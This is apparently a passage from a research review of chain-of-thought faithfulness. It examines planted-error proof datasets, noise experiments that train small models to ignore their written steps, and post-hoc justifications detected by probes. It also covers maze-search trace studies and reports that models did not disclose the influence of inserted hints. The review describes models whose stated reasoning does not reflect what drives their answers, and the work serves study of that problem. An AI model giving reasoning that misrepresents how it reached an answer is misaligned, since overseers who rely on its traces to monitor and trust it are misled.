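These labels all start from step validity but define it differently. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem computes 3 × 4 = 13 and then 13 − 5 = 8. FoVer checks each step separately, so it would label the subtraction correct. LeanPRM would label it incorrect because it comes after a failure. LeanPRM's labels after the first failure therefore mean that the proof has already broken down, not that a particular step does not follow.

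The methods also differ in how they deal with text-state agreement.

| Source of labels | What the program checks | Who compares the sentence with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Each step of a program's run | No one in the reported audit; o3 looks for errors in the prose |
| FoVer | Each formal step | No one, because the text is already formal |
| LeanPRM | Each Lean line up to the first failure | A language model |
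| FaithSieve | Selected claims, after translation | A language model, which experts tested on 135 statements |
| LeanSide | Each step, after translation | The student, if they look at the interpretation |

None of the labels concerns causal reliance, because they describe a text and not the model that wrote it.

According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained language models to write explanations that convey a verifier's verdict, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. These explanations could convey the verdict and still not reflect how the model reached its answer.

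The number of step labels that survive the rewriting is the same whichever model trains on the data set, but researchers have to measure causal reliance separately for each trained model, and again after any further training.

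## How are unfaithful steps with known labels built, and do they resemble real ones?

Training or testing a detector of unfaithful reasoning requires faulty examples with trustworthy labels. Labelling the faults that models produce on their own is slow and uncertain, so some researchers create the faults themselves. They can plant an invalid step in a trace, train a model on noisy data until it ignores its own steps, or instruct a model to justify an answer they supply. A planted error usually violates step validity, noisy training can remove causal reliance, and an instruction controls only how the text is produced.

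### Planting an error in a verified proof

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build pairs of proofs that are identical up to a planted error. A program constructs a correct proof backwards from its conclusion, and a symbolic prover checks that each step follows. The program then picks step $k$, corrupts it, and recomputes the later steps as if the corrupted one were sound:

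$$C^+ = (s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},\,s_k,\,s_{k+1},\dots), \qquad C^- = (s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},\,\tilde{s}_k,\,\tilde{s}_{k+1},\dots).$$

In the pencil problem, this would mean replacing 12 with 13 and then subtracting correctly to get 8. The pair shows where the reasoning first went wrong and how the mistake affected the later steps. Chi and Wang call the faulty proof a first-error counterfactual.

The rule used at step $k$ limits which errors the program can plant. For example, suppose exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is true, and $A$ is false. Then $B$ must be true, and a suitable error is to conclude that $B$ is false. A changed conclusion might still follow from the earlier steps by another route, so the prover tests for this, and the program discards any pair where the changed conclusion does follow.

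That test does not work for structural errors, such as using a fact before deriving it, repeating a finished step, or arguing in a circle. The conclusion may still be true, so the program checks the order and direction of the steps instead.

One published pair of proofs concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. The correct proof derives that he makes animal-shaped pastries, and from this that baking brings him joy. The faulty proof omits the step about pastries and concludes directly that baking brings him joy. It still reaches the correct final conclusion, that he never took over the family bakery.

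However, the missing fact follows from facts already in the faulty proof, so the conclusion about joy does too. Saparov and He would have called this step valid but not atomic. It also meets Chi and Wang's own general definition of a valid step, which requires only that the conclusion be derivable from what came before. The label here means that the proof skipped a step. Missing prerequisites and repeated steps make up about 10 percent of the 20,000 training examples, so a noticeable share of the "errors" may be valid steps.

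Like LeanPRM, Chi and Wang label every step after the first error as wrong. The last two steps of the Monkey Buns proof therefore count as wrong, although the correct proof reaches the same two conclusions.

### Keeping the label out of the wording

If the correct and faulty proofs differed in style, a checker could learn to tell them apart by style and ignore the logic. Chi and Wang therefore have a language model write one background story for each pair and assign two sentences to each symbol, one for "true" and one for "false". Both proofs use the same sentences. The model then translates the rules and steps.

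The verbaliser's input identifies the faulty steps and the kind of error in each. This probably makes silent corrections less likely, because the labels show that the mistakes are deliberate. But the verbaliser could also give a mistake away, for instance by writing "this assumes a fact not yet established". Chi and Wang therefore ban words such as "error", "wrong" and "invalid" from the text that the checker reads, and less obvious ones such as "evidence", "established", "assumes", "depends" and "repeats".

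The ban may not remove every clue. According to the appendix, it applies from the first invalid step onward. If correct steps can still contain "depends" or "established", those words are evidence that a step is correct. When a step is correct, the verbaliser's prompt also asks for a short explanation of why the conclusion fits, which an erroneous step may lack. Chi and Wang don't report training a classifier on the wording alone, which would test for such clues. The problem may be smaller in their main experiments, where each step consists of its facts, rule and conclusion, and the free-text explanation is optional.

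They also report no audit of the translation, so we don't know how many labels are still correct after it. The published examples suggest that the stories match the logic only loosely. The story about Monkey Buns describes him as a cheerful man who grew up in a family bakery, but the proof relies on the facts that he often seems gloomy and that no one in his family ever ran a bakery.

In another example, a planted error sounds more natural than the correct step. London, the main character, spent their childhood far from any coast. A rule says that London either grew up near a coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. It follows that London learned to navigate by sound, but a reader who forgot the rule might well prefer the faulty conclusion that London did not. Such examples are useful for teaching a checker to follow the stated rules, but may be less useful for teaching it what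 mistakes look like in ordinary prose, where the reasons usually relate to the conclusion.

### What checkers do with planted errors

Chi and Wang tested five models on 100 proofs of seven to ten steps. They measured how often each model classified a step correctly and how often it found the first error.

| Model | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
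| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

They conclude that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. Some gap would appear in any case, because a model that judges steps one at a time has to judge every step up to the error correctly. If the error is at step four and the judgements are independent, an accuracy of 86.6 percent per step gives

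$$0.866^4 \approx 0.56,$$

which is close to GPT-5's 57.5 percent. The same calculation predicts 78 percent for Gemini-3.1, slightly less than it achieved. The comparison between Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 supports Chi and Wang better, since Kimi-K2.5 classified more steps correctly but found far fewer first errors. The sample is small, though, and most of the first-error figures are not whole percentages, so they can't be simple shares of 100 proofs.

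To test whether the data are useful for training, Chi and Wang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as process reward models. The original models wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the trained model chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. Compared with using the untrained model as the selector, this raised average accuracy across seven logic and language benchmarks from 52.8 to 59.1 percent for Llama and from 56.7 to 61.5 percent for Qwen. The best selectors trained on other data reached 57.5 and 61.0 percent, so the advantage over them was small.

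For Llama, it is unclear whether Chi and Wang's trained model beats majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers. They report an average of 57.4 percent for voting, but the seven scores beside it average 60.9 percent, which would beat the trained model. The same table lists 60.4 percent for a perfect selector on a benchmark where voting scored 72.0 percent. A perfect selector cannot score below voting, so at least one of those two figures is wrong. For Qwen, voting averaged 54.0 percent, and the trained model clearly beat it.

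These results do not show that planted errors resemble the ones models make. More than half of the 20,000 errors come from confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one of", because the program builds its proofs from rules of this kind. On ProcessBench, whose errors come from real mathematics solutions, training raised Llama's average F1 score (which combines performance on faulty and sound solutions) from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. Some of what the model learned from logic carried over to mathematics, but it still performed poorly. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover all the kinds of errors found in open-ended reasoning.

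### Training a model to ignore its own step

A planted error makes a trace wrong but does not determine whether any model relies on it. Wang and colleagues instead created unfaithfulness in the model itself. In their symbolic chains, $a \times b - c \rightarrow d - c \rightarrow o$, the model can work out the answer $o$ in two ways after writing $d$:

$$\text{stepwise: } o = d - c, \qquad \text{skip-step: } o = a \times b - c.$$

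A stepwise model uses only the written step, like Model A in the pencil problem, and a skip-step model uses only the original problem, like Model B. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues replace $d$ with a random number $d'$ and check whether the model's most likely answer changes. The interventional non-flip rate is the share of $n$ test problems in which it stays the same:

$$\text{INR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{o}_i(d_i) = \hat{o}_i(d_i')\big].$$

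A rate near 0 means that the model relies on the step, and a rate near 1 means that it ignores the step.

Wang and colleagues controlled which of the two methods the models learned by adding noise to the training data. With probability $\varepsilon_1$, they replaced $a$ or $b$ in the problem with a random number, and with probability $\varepsilon_2$ they replaced $d$ in the step. The final answer stayed the same. For example, the correct chain for $2 \times 9 - 19$ is

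$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96,$$

because $-1$ equals 96 modulo 97. With noise in the step it might become

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 40 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96.$$

The written step now leads to 21, so a model that relies on it will predict the wrong answer. With Chi and Wang's planted errors, by contrast, the later steps follow from the mistake.

### The noise threshold

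When the step had little noise, the models reasoned stepwise and the non-flip rate was close to 0. The rate rose sharply once the noise in the step passed a threshold that depended on the noise in the problem. In the blog post *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026), one of the researchers, adds that the models kept relying on the step even when it was slightly noisier than the problem.

This is a little surprising, since skipping the step would already have been slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute it to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Subtracting $c$ from $d$ takes one operation, while working from the problem takes two. When they lengthened the problem to three operations, the models tolerated more noise in the step before they stopped using it. In another test, without noise, they put the simpler expression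 before the longer one, and the answer still depended on the simpler one.

The way a model answers can also change during training. Wang and colleagues observed four phases with 1 percent noise in the problem and 10 percent noise in the step.

| Phase | How the model answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format | It learns where the symbols go | Still rising |
| Stepwise | From the written step | About 90% |
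| Mixed | From both if they agree, nearly at random if they conflict | About 90% |
| Skip-step | From the original problem | About 99% |

The accuracies in the stepwise and skip-step phases match the noise levels, because the step is misleading in about 10 percent of the chains and the problem in about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues interpret the mixed phase as an early form of self-verification, since the model has to compare the problem with the step to detect a conflict. The model's behavior in this phase is a poor way to answer, because the original problem is usually right when the two disagree. When both noise levels were 10 percent, the model stayed in the mixed phase until the end of the run.

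Wang and colleagues warn that long training on worked solutions may therefore make a model less faithful. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), another study of small transformers, suggests that prolonged training brings the trace and the answer into agreement. Both findings may hold, because a trace can agree with an answer that does not depend on it. The timing of the phases is also unpredictable. Three training sets drawn from the same distribution led to different phase changes and sometimes to a different final phase. A five-layer model passed through the early phases much faster than the standard three-layer one, but the four phases were clearly visible again when the arithmetic was harder.

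### The shortcut test

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a shortcut in the problem makes a model less likely to use the step. They changed the chains to

$$(a \pm b) \times c \;\rightarrow\; d \times c \;\rightarrow\; o$$

with arithmetic modulo 38, and treated the values 0, 2 and 19 for $c$ as shortcuts because the answer is then likely to be 0. This is always true for 0 and true half the time for 19, but for 2 it is true only about once in 19 problems.

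The text and the figure caption contradict each other. The text reports a lower non-flip rate on the shortcut problems and presents this as skip-step reasoning, but by definition a lower rate means that the model relies more on the step. According to the caption, the rate becomes large early. Two other measures in the appendix also suggest less reliance on the step, so "lower" is probably a slip for "higher".

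Even a higher rate would not show that the model was using the shortcut. If $c$ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever $d$ is, so changing $d$ cannot change the answer of a model that follows the step perfectly. If $c$ is 19, the answer stays the same half the time. With the three shortcut values equally common, a perfectly stepwise model would have an expected non-flip rate of

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{19}\right) \approx 0.52,$$

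compared with about 0.08 on the full range of problems. The other two measures have the same flaw, because a wrong $d$ often leads to the right answer when $c$ is 0 or 19. A fair test would count only the edits that should change the answer.

### Could a verbaliser's mistakes have the same effect?

The noise experiments suggest that a model trained on hybrid traces might learn to ignore the sentences it writes if many of them are wrong. This is an inference that Wang and colleagues did not test. Suppose a program computes 12 and then 7 for the pencil problem, but the verbaliser writes "Three boxes of four make thirteen. Giving away five leaves seven." The problem and the answer are correct, and only the sentence between them is wrong, as in the chain where $40 - 19$ led to 96. A model trained on many such traces would predict the answer better from the problem than from the sentence.

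The important comparison is between the reliability of the sentences and that of the problem statements. The audit of Jung and colleagues' rewritten logs suggested that perhaps 1 percent of the steps were false. Even that rate could make the sentences the less reliable source if the problem statements are almost perfect. The difference in reliability would be smaller if a language model also wrote the problem statements and made mistakes in them.

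The effect may be weaker in practice. Skipping one multiplication is easy, but skipping ten steps of a long problem may be beyond the model, and Wang and colleagues found that models rely more on the written step when the alternative is harder. A verbaliser's mistakes are also not uniformly random. A planted 13 is more likely to become 12 than 71, so a model might learn to recognise and undo the common mistakes. If the verbaliser carries a wrong number through several sentences, each sentence still follows from the previous one, and only the last connection teaches the model to ignore the text.

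The experiments used uniform random noise, one intermediate step and no natural language. The models were trained only to predict the next token, while many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. Zhong proposes that reasoning traces with little noise may turn "pattern-matching models into causal reasoners" but notes that he has not tested this beyond the synthetic task.

### Asking a model to justify an answer

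A simpler method is to prompt a model for unfaithful prose. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave seven open-weight models mathematics problems under two conditions. In the "genuine" condition, the model solved the problem step by step, and the researchers kept the trace only if the answer was correct. In the "post-hoc" condition, the prompt gave the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing" reasoning that led to it. Both kinds of trace therefore end in the correct answer.

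The researchers removed the instruction, fed each trace back into the model, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell post-hoc traces from genuine ones. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random post-hoc trace above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new traces the probes scored from 0.56 to 0.81, and all seven models showed a statistically significant difference. Simple features of the text, such as style, did little better than chance for five of the models.

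The post-hoc label shows how a trace was produced, but doesn't establish that the model ignored its steps. Both conditions use the same problems, so the model could solve many of them without being given the answer. It may have worked through the steps as usual and found that they led to the answer in the prompt. The probe could also be detecting an effort to sound convincing, which only the post-hoc prompt asked for.

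### Do these traces resemble the human-labelled ones?

Angdembay and colleagues next tested whether probes trained on the constructed traces could identify the traces that experts had labelled unfaithful in FaithCoT-Bench. If instructed justification were a good substitute for unfaithfulness without an instruction, the probes should work at least partly on those traces.

They also tried a construction based on hints. They took problems a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, adding a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by the correct option. They kept a trace if the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. The table gives average scores across the model's layers, separately for traces with wrong and right answers.

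| Probe trained on | Model | Human-labelled traces, wrong answers | Human-labelled traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed justification | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Instructed justification | Qwen 2.5 7B | Not given | 0.517 |
| Unmentioned hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Unmentioned hint | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the score of 0.616 was significantly above chance. The probes trained on instructed justifications did not identify the human-labelled cases, even though the instructed traces were easy to tell from genuine ones in most of the models. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that a detector built or tested on instructed justifications may be measuring the wrong thing.

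The evidence is strongest for Llama's wrong answers, where the instructed probe scored below chance while the hint probe transferred. But instructed justifications end in correct answers, so it is more natural to compare them with human-labelled traces that do too. Llama had only 26 unfaithful traces of this kind, and even a probe trained on the human labels was not reliably better than chance. The Qwen result is more informative because a probe trained on the human labels scored 0.70 on Qwen's correct answers, while the instructed probe averaged 0.517.

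The hint construction has its own weaknesses. With Llama, hint traces from mathematics problems helped, but those from LogiQA, a set of logic questions, did not. With Qwen the reverse was true, although that result was exploratory. The hint traces end in correct answers, yet they resembled human-labelled unfaithful traces with wrong answers, and Angdembay and colleagues could not identify what the two kinds of trace have in common.

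The hint also may not have caused every change of answer. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, and Llama solved 59 percent of the problems when it tried again without the hint. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 traces for problems that Llama failed on both of two further attempts, the transfer score was similar, at 0.596, but no longer statistically significant.

A probe trained only on the questions did not transfer to the human-labelled traces, so problem difficulty probably does not explain the original result.

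### What the comparison can validate

The test treats the human labels as the standard, but they are only expert judgements of a text and have changed since the benchmark was published. The original paper counted 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers among 1,183, while the public release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has 107 among 1,303. The share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers rose from 52 to 69 percent. A construction might match one version of the labels better than the other, but nobody can check this because the older labels are no longer public.

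The labels may even conflict with causal reliance. FaithCoT-Bench includes a score for how much deleting a step changes the probability of the answer. If annotators were detecting reliance on the steps, traces labeled faithful should score higher on average. Angdembay and colleagues found the opposite, with the score ranking a faithful trace above an unfaithful one only 35 percent of the time. They suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a justification written around a fixed answer may no longer support that answer.

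On this account, the model did not strictly need some of the traces that experts call faithful. So an instructed justification could differ from the human-labelled cases and still be a good example of a model ignoring its steps. To test this, a researcher would have to edit the steps in the instructed traces and check whether the model's answers change as they should.

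## Do models trained on checkable traces use the states they write?

Training on correct traces teaches a model to write correct states, but the model may still work out its answer directly from the problem. The largest set of experiments on this question uses A\* search, because a program can replay its traces line by line.

### Replaying a search through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through 30 × 30-cell mazes. The models used the design of a small Qwen model with its vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They started from random weights and trained only on mazes. Each training set had 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, an A\* trace in Lehnert and colleagues' `create` and `close` format, and the resulting path, called the plan. The traces contain no natural language.

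One training set used mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one direct route connects the start and the goal. The other used mazes with walls placed at random, which allows loops. The researchers tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each type, and on three types that neither model was trained on: two more kinds of loop-free maze, and caves carved out by a random walk.

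The validator keeps its own lists of discovered and explored cells and updates them as it reads the trace. It reports a fault if the search enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, explores a cell it has not discovered, or stops before the goal. It also reports a fault if the plan differs from the path the search found. Any fault makes the whole trace invalid. The listed faults don't cover the cost figures on each line or whether the search took the cell with the lowest total, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily an accurate run of A\*.

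On mazes of the type it was trained on, the loop-free model got 79.9 percent of the plans right, and 97.7 percent of those followed a valid trace. For the random-wall model, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent. Valid traces were less common on longer problems. Another model was trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new problems of that length, 87.9 percent of its correct plans had valid traces, but only 51.8 percent did on problems that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

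Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. The validator is very strict, though. A trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 lines, and if errors on different lines are independent, a validity of 51.8 percent implies that

$$0.518^{1/850} \approx 0.9992$$

of the lines are legal. An illegal line can also belong to a branch that the search later abandons, where it need not affect the route. A correct plan after an invalid trace is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the trace.

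The paper also reports "a pronounced lack of correlation" between correct plans and valid traces, but its error counts suggest a strong correlation for the loop-free model. Across all five test sets, about 96 percent of this model's correct plans followed a valid trace. In 8.2 percent of all responses, the search was legal but the plan did not match it. If those plans were wrong, as they almost always would be in a maze with one route, a legal search preceded only about 15 percent of the wrong plans. Part of the gap between 96 and 15 percent comes from the two types of maze with loops, on which the model failed completely.

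The mismatched plans are the most direct sign in these experiments that a model did not follow its trace. The loop-free model wrote a different plan after roughly one in six of its legal searches. It may not have used the search in those cases, or it may have made a mistake copying the route from a long text.

### Training on another maze's trace

Next, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces between problems. Each example still had a maze and its correct plan, but the search trace between them came from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

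| Test mazes | Loop-free training, own traces | Loop-free training, swapped | Random-wall training, own traces | Random-wall training, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free (Wilson) | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Loop-free (Kruskal) | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Loop-free (depth-first) | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

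The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically wrote a search of some other maze. On familiar mazes, they then usually wrote a correct plan for the maze they had been given. A model trained on loop-free mazes and plans without traces got only 10.0 percent right, so the irrelevant traces helped a lot. The result for random-wall mazes held up with different starting weights and with a different shuffle.

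Valid traces are unnecessary for high accuracy in this setting, but it is less clear why irrelevant ones help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy fell and then recovered as they swapped a growing share of the traces in a smaller data set. The extra tokens may also help by giving the model more computation before it produces a plan. Training on meaningless filler instead of traces could have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not include this test.

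### Reinforcement learning and validity

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those with higher rewards. On random-wall mazes, the accuracy of the model trained on its own traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while validity among the correct plans fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

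Multiplying the two figures shows what changed:

| Share of all random-wall problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, valid trace | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Correct plan, invalid trace | 10.6% | 50.4% |

The whole improvement came from correct plans with invalid traces. The fault that became more common was exploring a cell the trace had never recorded as discovered, which rose from 18.0 to 40.2 percent of all this model's responses. One missing `create` line can cause this fault, so the model may partly have learned to leave out bookkeeping, although the paper does not test this.

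Reinforcement learning did not have this effect on the loop-free model, whose accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9 to 89.6 percent while the validity of its traces rose slightly, from 97.1 to 98.2 percent. The version trained on swapped traces reached 99.5 percent accuracy, though none of its traces were valid.

Validity also varies between runs. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the random-wall model from different starting weights, they reported a validity of 58.9 percent on its own type of maze, compared with 81.1 percent in the first run. The second run's validity figures may be shares of all problems rather than of correct plans, because each is slightly lower than the plan accuracy beside it. If so, the figure comparable to the first run's 81.1 percent would be 90.8 percent. Either way, the two runs differ by about 10 points or more, and the reinforcement learning results appear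 to come from a single run.

### What would a test of reliance look like?

Nothing in another maze's search predicts the plan, so using their traces could not have helped the swapped models. This is an extreme case of what happened in the arithmetic experiments, where small models stopped using a step once it became too noisy. A model trained on unswapped traces could read the route from the search, like Model A in the pencil problem, or work from the maze alone, like Model B. The swapped models' success does not show which it does. In their discussion, Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text need not have an interpretable meaning.

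The maze study includes no edit that would test whether a model's plan causally depends on its trace. For example, in a maze with two routes, a researcher could supply a legal search that finds the longer route. A model that relies on its trace should then write the longer plan.

Tests of this kind exist for other tasks. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes one for very small networks that compute two numerical states before choosing an answer. The main edit changes the first state in a way that should change the second but not the answer. Another edit should change the answer. Control edits, such as replacing a state with the same value, help distinguish the effect of the new value from the effect of the intervention itself. A similar pair of edits would work well for a maze, where changing an abandoned branch should not change the plan.

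*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies the idea to large reasoning models. It inserts a hint at the start of the model's own trace and leaves the question unchanged. If an item the model normally includes then disappears from its answer, the inserted text is responsible. The insertions affected the outputs, and the models did not disclose this when asked about the missing item. Intermediate text can therefore influence an answer, although the model would not have written the inserted hint itself.

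*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) exchanges natural traces between an earlier and a later version of a model, which avoids using artificial text. The earlier version's traces ended in the right answer on 90 problems and the later version's on 97. The earlier version was 7 percentage points more accurate with the later version's traces than with its own, and the later version was 4 points more accurate with its own traces than with the earlier version's. The supplied trace therefore affected accuracy, but a complete trace includes its conclusion, so a model that just copied the final number would show the same effect.

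### The maze experiment in sentences

An appendix to *Beyond Semantics* repeats the comparison with hybrid traces written in template English. Each sentence gives a cell, its costs, and whether the search added it to the open list or closed it. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on English, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. The table again gives the percentage of correct plans.

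| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free (Wilson) | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Loop-free (Kruskal) | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Loop-free (depth-first) | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the main experiments, because training on swapped traces still produced large gains over the untrained model. But training on plans alone produced similar or larger gains on four of the five types of maze, so the swapped traces added little or nothing. Correct traces beat swapped ones on every type, by almost 23 points on depth-first mazes. On the loop-free mazes, whenever the model trained on correct traces produced a correct plan, its trace was also valid.

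The main result therefore does not carry over well to the one version with sentences. Pretraining may already provide enough information about mazes to make extra tokens unnecessary, which would remove the benefit of irrelevant text. The content of the traces still seems to have helped the model with unfamiliar mazes, though this was a single preliminary experiment.

### Question answering with wrong facts

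Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, made a similar comparison with questions about short texts. One question asks where a man worked while he was employed by a university from 1965 to 1966. The trace first classifies the relation in time as "during", then quotes the fact that he worked for a museum from 1964 to 1975. Both steps are ordinary sentences that a program can compare with the data set's annotations.

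For the incorrect traces, the researchers chose a wrong category and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. They used CoTemp QA (questions about overlapping events), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning exercises). The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

| Data set | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
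| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows and did worse in three. In five rows, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces. These results fit the claim that correct steps do not reliably improve answers, but they don't show that the content of the steps is irrelevant.

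Even after training on incorrect traces, the Llama 1B model quoted the relevant fact for 73.6 percent of the CoTemp questions. On MARCO, both small models retrieved the right text more often after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. Training consistently on irrelevant facts should not produce these results, so some of the "incorrect" traces may have contained the right fact, or the scoring may have been too generous.

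The statistics are also weak evidence. Bhambri and colleagues tested for a relation between correct traces and correct answers, found no significant one, and concluded that the two are independent. Failing to detect a relation does not establish independence, especially since they tested only models trained with incorrect traces, and that training would itself weaken any relation. They also report that a Llama model trained on correct traces wrote a correct trace before a wrong answer in 94.8 percent of MARCO samples, but this cannot be a share of all samples because the same model answered 33.7 percent of the questions correctly.

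The study also compared traces that help models with traces that people like. A hundred participants were split into four groups, and each group rated one kind of trace. On a five-point scale for whether the reasoning explained the model's conclusion, the two-step traces scored 4.86 and the long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.31. But three of the four models did best after training on the R1 traces, and the two-step traces gave the worst results of the kinds compared. Like the expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench, these ratings are judgements of the text, so they aren't evidence that a model causally relies on its trace.

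### When answers become right before traces do

*Beyond Semantics* mostly examines finished models. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* follows trace and answer during training. Its 12-layer transformers learned symbolic facts about invented entities and then had to combine them, for instance by listing the heights of three people and naming the tallest. The study defines an "unfaithfulness gap" as

$$P(\text{answer correct}) - P(\text{answer and trace both correct}),$$

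which is the share of responses with a right answer and a wrong trace.

At first the gap was near zero because the models could do neither task. It widened as answers improved ahead of complete responses, then closed late in training. On harder versions of a task, the gap was larger and took longer to close. The paper attributes this pattern to the models finding a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the trace.

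Part of the gap has simpler causes. Picking one of three people at random gives the right answer a third of the time, even if the trace is wrong. In the sorting task, the answer could earn partial credit but the complete response had to be entirely correct, so a half-sorted list would also add to the gap. The paper also reports that accuracy on the intermediate steps alone rose faster than accuracy on the answers. So the models were often learning to write the right states before they could give the right answer, even though some right answers appeared beside wrong states.

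The study also used causal tracing, which looks for the internal representations that are critical to an answer. In a task that required following two links, such as from a person to their employer and then to the employer's city, the answer depended clearly on tokens in the trace. A model trained without traces failed completely at this task with new entities. On a comparison task, a model without traces was right 91 percent of the time, and tracing found no clear dependence on particular tokens when a model did write a trace. This fits the idea that a model uses its written steps when it cannot solve the task without them.

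Sorting fits less neatly. Accuracy on lists of three was 92 percent with traces and 18 percent without them, yet tracing again found no clear pattern. The model's dependence on the traces may have been spread over too many tokens to stand out. In a task that required finding the one item common to two lists, the model wrote the correct intermediate states 93 percent of the time but could rarely use them, giving the correct answer 1 percent of the time.

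### The case against calling it thinking

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from the maze and question-answering results that researchers should stop describing intermediate text as thinking or reasoning. *Position* comes from the same research group as the two experimental studies, so it is not independent support for them.

Their first argument is that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without directly rewarding the text before it, so there is little reason to expect that text to be valid. Phrases such as "aha" and "wait" are common in human writing, and a model can imitate them without any sudden insight. Writing "aha" changes the next step only by adding one token to the model's input.

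Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the use of length as a measure of effort. The length of the loop-free model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the A\* search on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on random-wall mazes. When the researchers removed all the walls, the model solved 5 of 100 mazes and often wrote until it ran out of space. This is good evidence that length can reflect unfamiliarity. But the model solved none of the random-wall mazes, so its traces there are weak evidence about how length relates to difficulty when a model succeeds.

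The practical concern is false trust. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study by Palod and colleagues in which people who could not check an answer were more willing to accept it when they also saw the reasoning or a summary of it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They recommend verifying the solution itself, and treating the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct solution more likely. In their notation, an addition $PA$ is useful for a task $T$ if

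$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T),$$

and nothing in this condition requires $PA$ to make sense to a person.

The position is narrower than the title suggests. It is compatible with the possibility that intermediate text is sometimes interpretable, and with research on how the text helps a model. It also does not apply to tool calls, because they must have a meaning outside the model. By that standard, a calculation in a GSM8K solution would be meaningful whenever the external calculator runs it.

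Checking the solution is good advice when a checker exists, and a maze plan is easy to verify. Many answers are not, so a reader may have only the reasoning to go on. The evidence justifies a warning against trusting a trace because it reads well. It gives much less support to the view that traces cannot be made reliable, because none of these models had training that discouraged them from going directly from problem to answer without using the trace.

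### Training a model to use its text

Jia and colleagues, who analyse faithfulness as a flow of information, tried to supply that training. When a model answers correctly in ordinary reinforcement learning, the update can strengthen a direct path from the prompt to the answer as well as the path through the chain of thought. They left the sampled responses and rewards unchanged and altered only the update, in four ways:

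- The update mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the update is being computed.
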